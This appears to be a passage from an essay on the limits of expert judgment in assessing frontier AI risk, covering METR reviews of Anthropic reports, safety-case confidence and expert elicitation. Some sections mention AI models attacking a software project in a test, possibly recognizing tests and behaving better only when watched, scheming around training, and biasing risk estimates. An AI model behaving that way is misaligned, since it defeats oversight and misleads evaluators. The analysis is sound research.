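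Experts' failure to beat novices at long-range political forecasting does not settle whether politics has regularities to learn. An expert who makes one ten-year forecast every year of a 40-year career will see only about 30 outcomes before retiring. Feedback this slow could keep experts at the level of novices even if such regularities existed, and the same delay affects long-range forecasts about AI. If a rule or another group of forecasters did well at the same task, that would show the task was possible.

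Feedback can also be fast and plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings like this "wicked". His example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Similarly, a manager who gives the best assignments to the recruits she expects to succeed may be causing the success that seems to confirm her judgment.

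### Skill at one task and not another

In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed research on many professions. He found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, insurance analysts and others. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

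Kahneman thinks that being skilled at some of a job's tasks but not others helps produce the illusion of validity. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, and may become good at predicting such reactions. Feedback on whether the patient is well five years later is sparse and ambiguous, but the therapist may feel just as confident predicting that. In Klein's experience, engineers and weather forecasters are less prone to this misplaced confidence. They get clear feedback, face direct consequences for errors, and usually resist giving opinions outside their own area.

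Shanteau identified features that separated his two lists, including predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback. He derived these features from the lists, so the lists are not an independent test of them. Lin and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence on feedback, because they chose at random who received it.

### How to tell whether the conditions hold

Someone outside a field can check most of these conditions without judging the experts' reasoning. The first two concern the task, the next four concern what the expert has had a chance to learn, and the last concerns confidence.

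1. The outcome is predictable. On new cases, at least one person or rule does clearly better than a forecaster who gives every case the average rate.
2. The regularities last. A method that worked on cases from five years ago works about as well on recent ones.
3. The expert has practiced this exact task. The expert can point to 100 or so earlier predictions of the same kind whose outcomes are known. With 100 predictions, a hit rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.
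4. Feedback is quick and nearly complete. If someone picks 20 of the expert's older cases at random, the expert can state what happened in almost all of them and learned it soon enough to adjust later predictions. The sample has to include people the expert turned down.
5. The outcome is clear. Two people who do not know the prediction would record the same result.
6. The prediction does not cause the outcome. The expert has no influence over the result, or the prediction also holds in cases where nobody acted on it.
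7. Confidence has its own record. The expert wrote down how sure they were before learning the outcomes, and the predictions made with high confidence came true more often than the others.

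## How AI assessors use judgment, and how AI forecasts have fared

People who assess the most advanced AI models cannot pass most of these checks. Suppose an assessor has judged 20 models unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and none has caused one. Even if every model had carried a 1 percent risk, the assessor would have this perfect record about 82 percent of the time.

Assessors have plenty of measurements. They give a model tasks in programming, hacking or biology and count how many it completes, but they need judgment to decide what the count implies about harm outside the test.

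METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had to rely on judgment when it assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It wanted to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model did too well for the tasks to set a limit, and solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this holistic judgment on the trend across earlier models, a little information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had noticed in the model, such as a poor choice of what to measure in an open-ended research task.

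### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a capability threshold, the ability to fully automate AI research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were no longer informative because the model scored too close to the maximum. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It had also surveyed staff about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

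The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the 16 employees chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then contacted the other five and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 out of 16 participants, not all 16.

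Even a unanimous result would have meant little, because 16 people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would all have picked the lowest answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

The follow-up could also move the result only toward lower risk, because Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic opened the survey by telling employees that it would use their answers to help rule a stricter safety level in or out, and in the key table it asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure.

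METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's original report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. The employees may well have been right, but their answers gave outsiders little reason to think so.

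METR also objected to what the survey measured. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up dangerously. An employee could correctly answer that the model could not replace a researcher, and that answer would not reveal this risk.

### Probabilities in words

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (August 2026), covers the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behavior. Based on each claim, Anthropic calls such misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat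 unlikely".

Whether four such claims add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 15 percent and "somewhat unlikely" means 30 percent, and that each figure is what an assessor would conclude from that evidence alone, starting from even odds. If the four lines of evidence are independent, their odds multiply:

(15/85)² × (30/70)² ≈ 0.006

The combined probability is then about 0.6 percent. But if all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, the probability could stay near 15 percent. Assessors have to judge how independent the evidence is, and their judgment can change the answer 25-fold.

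Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of the argument in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training. A judgment based on limited capabilities goes out of date as soon as the models improve. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

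This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. More access does not remove the need for judgment. In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive private data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the same report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

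Readers cannot easily check such a judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. If they publish only a verdict on the overall risk, outsiders have no good way to tell a careful evaluator from one who is too friendly to the company.

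### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case can make judgments easier to find, because it splits one large claim into smaller ones that an assessor can question separately. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of a published template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The part they analyzed has seven components, and the argument fails if any of them is wrong. If doubts about the components are independent and an assessor is 99.3 percent sure of each, the confidence in the whole is

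0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

A more cautious method simply adds the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7 percent make 4.9 percent, so the answer is almost the same.

An assessor who was 90 percent sure of each of the seven components would be only 48 percent sure of the whole. One who was 98 percent sure of each would be 87 percent sure of the whole. It would take hundreds of similar judgments with known outcomes to tell whether an assessor's "99.3 percent" should be 98 percent. A complete safety case also has many more than seven components. With 50, an assessor would have to be about 99.9 percent sure of each to be 95 percent sure of the whole.

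Barrett and colleagues note that supporting the same claim with independent arguments could ease the problem. If two such arguments each have an 80 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 percent. This holds only if the arguments don't share a weakness, and deciding whether they do again requires judgment.

Harms that nobody has foreseen are especially hard to judge. The template includes the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", but an assessor cannot test for an attack that no one has imagined. The template's argument instead depends on two assumptions, that incident monitoring will detect every novel attack within a day and that the developer will take the model offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. Barrett and colleagues doubt the first, since attackers try to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited weaknesses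 for long periods before anyone noticed. To judge the second, an assessor has to predict whether executives would switch off a product that earns money.

To estimate probabilities like these, Barrett and colleagues tried replacing human experts with a language model. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini played roles such as economist or futurist for up to five rounds. The copies gave a 67 percent probability that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, and a 19 percent probability that models scheme to get around their training. Estimates for six other worries ranged from 62 to 73 percent.

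The copies agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points on each question. This agreement does not show that they were right, because they were all the same model, they saw one another's answers, and the procedure stopped once the standard deviation fell below 10 points. Barrett and colleagues also tested the panel on 100 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, but good calibration does not show that it could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

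### From test scores to probabilities

Human experts disagree widely when they translate a test score into a risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in AI and cybersecurity how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware. The experts started from a 25 percent chance of success without a model, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They then considered five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its model could solve.

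Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, but only seven answered every question, and two of those had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per task to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it and revise. The table gives the final estimates of the five experts with usable answers for every task.

| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
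|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

On the hardest task, the five estimates average 58 percent, but none is between 38 and 70. If criminals reached this step in 1,000 attacks, Group B would expect the model to add 130 successes, and Group A would expect at least 450.

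The groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B replied, in effect, that a puzzle is one isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a model well for it. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles would not settle this disagreement. An experiment might settle it by measuring how much a model helps people with realistic work.

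Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group. For the puzzle that took humans about four hours, Group A's first estimates ranged from 40 to 60 percent and its final ones from 55 to 60. But neither group heard the other's argument, so one persuasive person in each could have produced much of the gap between the groups. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with every task because the tasks kept getting harder. Five experts are too few to show how a larger panel would have divided.

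### Risk models without outcomes to test them

Creating malware is only one step in an attack, and estimating the damage takes many such judgments. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for combining them. Analysts choose a scenario and break it into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They estimate these quantities for attacks made without AI and choose benchmarks relevant to each. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change with AI models at about five levels of ability. For every quantity, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce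 a range for the yearly damage.

This method combines judgments mechanically and requires experts to state what they believe about each step. But the arithmetic cannot correct an error shared by all the inputs. If the experts set each of five multiplied quantities at 1.5 times its true value, the estimated damage will be about 7.6 times the true figure. Such errors are plausible because the same experts estimate every quantity in a model.

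The work is also slow. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time effort. The method's developers therefore also tried using language models as estimators, with five detailed expert profiles instead of Barrett's 50 brief ones. They report that the language models' answers closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, which is weak support when the two groups disagree with each other. They also found that the estimates barely changed when they swapped one hacking benchmark for another, which shows consistency but not accuracy.

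In 2026, 22 specialists discussed the unsolved problems in AI risk modeling at a workshop. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that expert judgment depends on other evidence, because "without any prior data to calibrate on, experts struggle to give informed judgments." An insurer can check a model of flood risk against past floods, but AI risk modelers have no past catastrophes and few well-documented near misses to check their models against.

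Participants thought that people with good forecasting records might stand in for scarce specialists on some questions, but whether they could handle very technical ones remains open. They were particularly worried about using language models as estimators, because a model asked to judge the danger of AI is often built much like the systems under assessment, and a more capable one might detect the situation and bias its answers.

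Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. For instance, researchers could run an experiment on how much a chatbot helps novice hackers and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. This would score some of the judgments but leave out the chance that somebody attempts a catastrophic attack, or that a model acts against its developers in a way no one has thought of.

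### Forecasts with known outcomes

Within months or a few years, researchers can check forecasts about what AI can do and how much it helps people at work, but they have no comparable way to score judgments that a system will not cause a catastrophe.

METR doubted that the 16 Anthropic employees' answers were calibrated, partly because of its own research on programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24 percent, while economists expected 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

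After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them about 20 percent of their time. They had spent weeks working both with and without AI, but a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who already knew their projects thoroughly. In a later experiment, whose results METR published in February 2026, returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent less, though both margins of error included no change. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had become reluctant to work without AI and some did not submit the tasks where they expected it to help most. These results don't make the original forecasts more accurate, because those forecasts were about the earlier tools.

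Experts have also done poorly at predicting which AI research ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues gave human experts and language models pairs of competing ideas and asked which had performed better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, the experts chose correctly 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance. A language model trained on the results of thousands of earlier comparisons, and able to look up related papers, chose correctly 64.4 percent of the time. Strong general-purpose models without this training did no better than chance on the full set of pairs. The trained model's advantage therefore seems to come from learning from many past cases with recorded outcomes, which actuarial rules also rely on. The experts may have learned from far fewer cases, since researchers rarely test two rival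 ideas side by side.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests of its ability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute later checked the predictions that had come due by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the progress that occurred.

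| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists came closer on all four, but both groups put the chance of each result below 50%. The four errors share a cause, fast general progress in language models, so they are better evidence of one large mistake about the pace of AI than of four separate mistakes.

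Experts who misjudge AI's capabilities can misjudge risk as a result. In a 2025 study by the same institute, the typical biology or biosecurity expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect this before 2030, but testing showed that an existing model had already done it. By the experts' own estimates, the yearly risk was therefore already 1.5 percent, not 0.3 percent.

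People overestimated how much AI would help with work in the programmers' trial and underestimated its progress on tests of AI ability. Both errors would make sense if good test scores carry over to practical work only partly or slowly, as Group B argued about hacking puzzles. An assessor can't correct both errors just by becoming more optimistic or more pessimistic about AI in general.

Accuracy on short-term questions also does not show whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the typical superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the typical AI specialist put it at 3 percent. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the questions already settled with their estimates of such long-term risks and found no clear relationship.

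## What the record implies when no rule can be built from data

In most fields where researchers could compare the two, experts predicted no better than statistical rules and often worse. An assessor of a new AI system has no such rule, because nobody has the outcome data to build one. Expert judgment may still be worth considering in such cases, but the lack of a rule doesn't make it good enough.

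Experts are no more accurate when no rule can be built. In the meta-analysis of hiring, experts' predictions of job performance had an average validity of 0.28, and it would still have been 0.28 if the firms had lost the data behind their rules. Given two random applicants, a judge with that validity ranks the better one higher about 59 times in 100, assuming that ratings and performance follow bell curves.

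Where no rule can be built because outcome data are missing, experts are probably less accurate than usual, since they get no feedback either. This is inferred from how people learn, because accuracy can't be measured without outcomes. Dawes disputes the suggestion that experts might predict important long-range outcomes better than rules do, even if they don't for short-term ones such as grades. He argues that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, so experts could catch up only if rules lost accuracy faster, and nobody had given him a reason to expect that. He is right to put the burden of proof on those who favor experts, but his argument does not prove that experts stay behind.

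The record also shows that expert judgment has some value. Its validity was usually above zero, and it averaged 0.48 for predicting grades. There were exceptions, such as the Pennsylvania parole interviewers, whose ratings were almost unrelated to what parolees did. But experts select and code information well in nearly all settings. Dawes concludes that people, like Einhorn's pathologists, are much better at this than at integrating the information.

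Experts are inconsistent and choose poor weights because of how they combine facts in their heads, and these problems remain when there is no outcome data. It therefore seems sensible to let experts choose and rate the cues and to let a fixed procedure combine them. This is practical because a mechanical rule doesn't need outcome data if somebody knows the right cues and whether each one counts for or against the outcome. Applying this approach to fields without outcome data is again an inference that can't be tested directly there.

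### Rules made without outcomes

Wittman chose the weights in her scale for schizophrenia patients by judgment, and the scale still predicted far better than the hospital's psychiatrists. She could check it against outcomes afterward. Dawes considers a harder case, in which nobody can measure the criterion. A graduate school would like to admit students who will flourish throughout their careers, which he calls "professional self-actualization". Nobody has a good definition of it, and even with one, a school would have to wait at least 20 years after its students finished their doctorates to measure it.

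Dawes thinks the school still knows enough to make a rule. He says success of this kind almost certainly goes with intelligence, past accomplishment and the ability to "snow one's colleagues". Test scores, college grades and letters of recommendation roughly measure these three things, so the school can standardize the measures and add them up. The alternative is for a committee to weigh the same three measures by intuition, with no better information about the true criterion.

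In 1970 Dawes suggested dividing fellowship cuts among departments at the University of Oregon by a similar rule, which gave points for defined measures of merit and need. His committee told him that "you can't systemize human judgment." Six months later it adopted such a system because it realized it could not defend cutting fellowships by intuition. The rule made the cuts easier to justify, but nobody could say whether it made them wiser.

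Dawes's most detailed example is a dispute about police bullets. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullet with a hollow-point one, because the old bullet too often left the person it hit able to shoot back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts to support it, and everybody argued for or against particular bullets.

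The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do and ballistics experts what each bullet does. The policymakers cared about stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. The experts then rated each bullet on these three dimensions. The policymakers could not agree on how much each should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally.

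By the experts' ratings, the resulting bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point bullet the police had recommended. Stopping effectiveness depends mainly on the width of the entry wound, while injury and harm to bystanders depend mainly on how deeply the bullet penetrates. A more effective bullet therefore need not be more harmful, though both sides had assumed it must be. The city council and all the other parties accepted the choice.

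Equal weights only partly explain the good result. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both stopping effectiveness and harm, so any reasonable weights would have picked one of the remaining eight. The weights were also less neutral than they look, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Equal weights on three dimensions therefore gave harm about two thirds of the total. If the policymakers had treated harm as a single dimension, it would have counted for half, and a different bullet might have been chosen. People who choose the dimensions also partly choose the weights, even if they don't realize it.

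The evidence for the new bullet was the experts' ratings, not results from later shootings. The study therefore shows a way to organize judgment and settle a dispute, but it cannot show that the ratings were right.

Dana and Thomas (2006) provide better evidence on accuracy in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*. They argue that clinicians provide information that a table of frequencies cannot replace, but that a mechanical rule should be used to make the final prediction from it. In their first study, they built rules only from clinicians' speculations, and these rules performed well against regressions fitted to outcomes. In their second, holistic predictions were less accurate than those made by mechanically combining smaller judgments without further input from the judge.

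Dana and Thomas come closest to testing the inference from the record, because their first study built its rule without outcome data and used that data only to check the rule. Speculation works as a substitute for the data when clinicians know which facts matter and in which direction, but they may have learned this from patients whose outcomes they saw. Experts have no outcomes to learn from when a harm has never happened, so they may be guessing at the directions too.

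A rule of this kind also gives only a ranking. The sum of standardized cues can suggest that one AI model is riskier than another, but it is not a probability. Dawes defends rankings because most social choices are comparative. A school wants its best applicants, and a city wants the best available bullet. But deciding whether to release an AI model often requires judging whether its risk is below some limit, and the least risky of five models could still be above it.

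### A cue that points the wrong way

Testers might have four cues about an AI model: how well it does on tests of hacking, how easily they get around its safeguards, how often its monitoring misses planted violations, and how often it attacks someone in a simulated scenario. A higher value on each appears to mean more danger. Suppose that each cue has a validity of 0.3 for some later harm and that every pair has a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example of equal weights. If all four cues do point in the assumed direction, their sum has a validity of 0.47.

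If one cue is actually related to the harm in the opposite direction, it lowers the sum's covariance with the harm from 1.2 to 0.6. The standard deviation of the sum also falls, from 2.53 to 2, because the reversed cue now tends to offset the others. The validity is therefore 0.6 / 2, or 0.30, the same as that of one correctly counted cue alone.

| Cues in the sum | Validity |
|---|---|
| Four, all directions right | 0.47 |
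| Three, all directions right | 0.44 |
| Four, one direction wrong | 0.30 |
| Four, two directions wrong | 0 |

Leaving out a doubtful cue lowers the validity of the sum by 0.03, while counting it backward lowers it by 0.17. Including the cue therefore improves expected validity only if the chance of having its direction right is above about 80 percent. Wainer's advice to drop cues with unclear directions matters much more here than in graduate admissions, where nobody doubts that good grades are a good sign. If an assessor had an independent 80 percent chance of being right about the direction of each of the four cues, the expected validity of the sum would be only about 0.31.

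These numbers are also generous, because nobody knows whether any cue measured in an AI test has a validity of 0.3 for catastrophic harm.

Some cues have uncertain directions. In July 2026 an AI model under test by the UK AI Security Institute attacked a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may only be better at recognizing tests and would attack more often if they saw no sign of one. A model's remark that it is being tested could therefore count in its favor, as candor, or against it, as a sign that its good behavior depends on the test.

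The same doubt applies to the attack rate. A low attack rate is good news, but it may mean very little if the model can recognize a test. Jackson and colleagues report that evaluation awareness was one of the workshop's concerns about using test results in risk models. Researchers could vary how realistic the scenario is and see whether the attack rate changes. Until they know, the assessor could leave out both the attack rate and the remarks about testing. In the example, the other three cues would still give 0.44.

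### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

When experts disagree, an assessor might give more weight to the better ones, but can't identify them from the question at issue if its answer is unknown. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that first tests the experts on about ten "seed" questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, above the high value 5 percent of the time, and on either side of the middle value equally often.

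The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, fit these percentages at least as badly. Suppose expert A's ranges contain all ten true answers, five on each side of the middle value. A's score is then about 0.55. For expert B, three true answers fall below the low value, three fall above the high value, and two fall in each of the middle parts, which gives a score of about 0.002.

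A second score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert who always gives very wide ranges is of little use. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. If B scored three times as high as A for narrowness, A would still get about 100 times B's weight. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Cooke's method is a mechanical rule, but its weights are fitted to the outcomes of the seed questions rather than those of the events being forecast.

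The weights can fit chance features of the seed questions, just as a regression can fit chance features of past cases. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested for this in 2017 with 33 studies. They set the weights from some of each study's seed questions and scored the forecasts on the rest. On a measure that combined calibration and narrowness, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 26 studies would be less than one in a thousand.

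But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and performance weights were somewhat less well calibrated than equal weights on the held-out questions. An engineer choosing a design may accept slightly worse calibration to get a much narrower range, while an assessor trying not to understate a risk might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

Colson and Cooke's test also cannot show whether the seed questions resemble the question at issue, because both the weights and the check come from seed questions. For AI, an analyst could ask about the next model's score on a test, or about how much a chatbot helps novices in an experiment whose results are due in a month. Good answers would show knowledge of the field and a realistic sense of its uncertainty. They would not necessarily show an ability to judge the chance of a catastrophe, since short-term accuracy did not settle the disagreement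 about extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

Cooke's method is most useful for the parts of a risk estimate that closely resemble measurable quantities. It can also identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, which is useful even when nobody can tell who is right.

### Whether understanding can replace a track record

Experts can reasonably reply that a person who knows why something happens may not need a record of past predictions. An astronomer can give the date of an eclipse centuries from now without having predicted one before, because the motions of the Sun and Moon are well understood. If AI researchers understand how training shapes a model, perhaps they can foresee dangers that no count of past cases could reveal. An actuarial rule would be useless for this because, as Recht points out, it assumes that the future will be like the past.

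The reply is right about eclipses, but people have checked the theory's predictions against thousands of observations, and a new astronomer can rely on that record. Understanding can replace an individual's track record when other people have already tested the theory on similar problems. A convincing explanation that nobody has tested is much weaker evidence.

Geotechnical engineering, the study of how soil and rock bear loads, is a demanding test of the case against unaided expert judgment, because its theory is well developed and engineers can drill into a site and measure the strength of the ground. In a 1976 study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, seven "internationally known" engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein,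 1980) reports that none of the seven ranges contained it.

The embankment was probably the one near Boston described in *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*. It was 40 feet high and had stood since 1968 on 120 feet of clay. In 1974 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the state's public works department planned to load one part of it until it failed, to test methods of prediction.

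If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But they were all predicting the same event with much the same theory, so a single unexpected feature of the clay could have misled most of them. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent misses would be.

A later test in Malaysia makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. In 1989 the highway authority built a trial embankment on soft clay by the Muar River and invited 30 consultants to predict its performance. El-Ramly, Morgenstern and Cruden report in *Probabilistic Stability Analysis of an Embankment on Soft Clay* that the predicted heights at failure were widely scattered, although everyone had the same detailed site data. The wide scatter is evidence of error because the embankment could fail at only one height, which turned out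 to be 4.7 meters above the ground.

El-Ramly and colleagues then analyzed the failure with full knowledge of what had happened. They calculated the factor of safety, which is the strength of the ground divided by the strength needed to hold the load. An embankment with a factor below 1 should fail. Their model used 10,000 sets of plausible values for the soil and the fill. At the height where the real embankment failed, the average factor was 1.11, and the chance that it was below 1 was only 24 percent. This shows how much uncertainty remained after a detailed investigation of the site, but it does not refute the model, because an event with a 24 percent chance is not very surprising.

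Although the mechanism is well understood, the engineers also needed a record of past failures to correct their calculation. They measured the clay's strength by turning a bladed tool in the ground, then multiplied the reading by a correction factor that Laurits Bjerrum had derived from earlier failures of embankments and slopes. For the main clay layers, the factor was about 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and it was one of the two main sources of uncertainty.

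Engineers' knowledge is still useful. According to *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability*, a 2004 article, experts in the field estimate average trends well but underestimate the uncertainty around them. They protect themselves with a safety margin. El-Ramly and colleagues calculate that an embankment 3.3 meters high would have had a factor of safety of 1.42, which ordinary practice would accept, and a 1.4 percent chance of failure. The real embankment stood until it was 1.4 meters higher. Engineers who could not predict the height at which it would fail could still have built a safe embankment by keeping it well below that height.

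AI assessors are in a weaker position than these engineers. They have no comparably tested theory of when a model will behave dangerously, and no record of past catastrophes to derive a correction factor from. We can fairly safely infer that their ranges are at least as likely to be too narrow as the engineers'. They can still use margins, for example by restricting a model well before tests suggest that it could do serious harm. But a margin requires a measure whose higher values are known to be worse, and an uncertain cue such as a model's remarks about being tested does not provide one.

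Confidence that they understand a mechanism can also lead experts to ignore available records of past outcomes. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the problems that arose during construction. Slovic and colleagues note that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a new dam's probability of failure. An assessor who believes a case is unprecedented should first look for a rough count of outcomes in similar cases.

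Murray and colleagues give an example involving AI, in which the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk even though there are no attacks to study. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 30 years, a constant yearly risk above about 10 percent is hard to believe, because a 10 percent risk would leave only a 4 percent chance of 30 years without one. The bound is loose, and it applies to the years before the new AI system existed. It is most useful as a starting point from which experts have to justify any increase.

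### What assessors can still do

Assessors can first have several people rate each cue without seeing one another's ratings. Averaging the ratings of Goldberg's 29 psychologists raised their validity from 0.28 to 0.35. By the formula for equal weights, this implies that two psychologists' ratings had a typical correlation of about 0.63. Averaging the ratings of five psychologists would then have given a validity of about 0.33, so a small panel is enough to get most of the gain. If raters discuss a cue before settling their ratings, as the experts on AI-assisted malware did, their errors may become more alike, and averaging then removes less of the error.

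Dana and Thomas's second study supports rating the parts separately instead of giving one overall verdict, but this works only if the list of parts is reasonably complete. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which mechanics with about 15 years' experience estimated why cars fail to start. Some saw a diagram of six main causes plus "all other problems", and others saw one with three of the six causes missing. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have put about 44 percent of failures under "other", but they put 22 percent there. Lay people did worse, but even the experienced mechanics overlooked half of what was missing. An AI assessor might therefore ask someone who has not seen the list to write their own.

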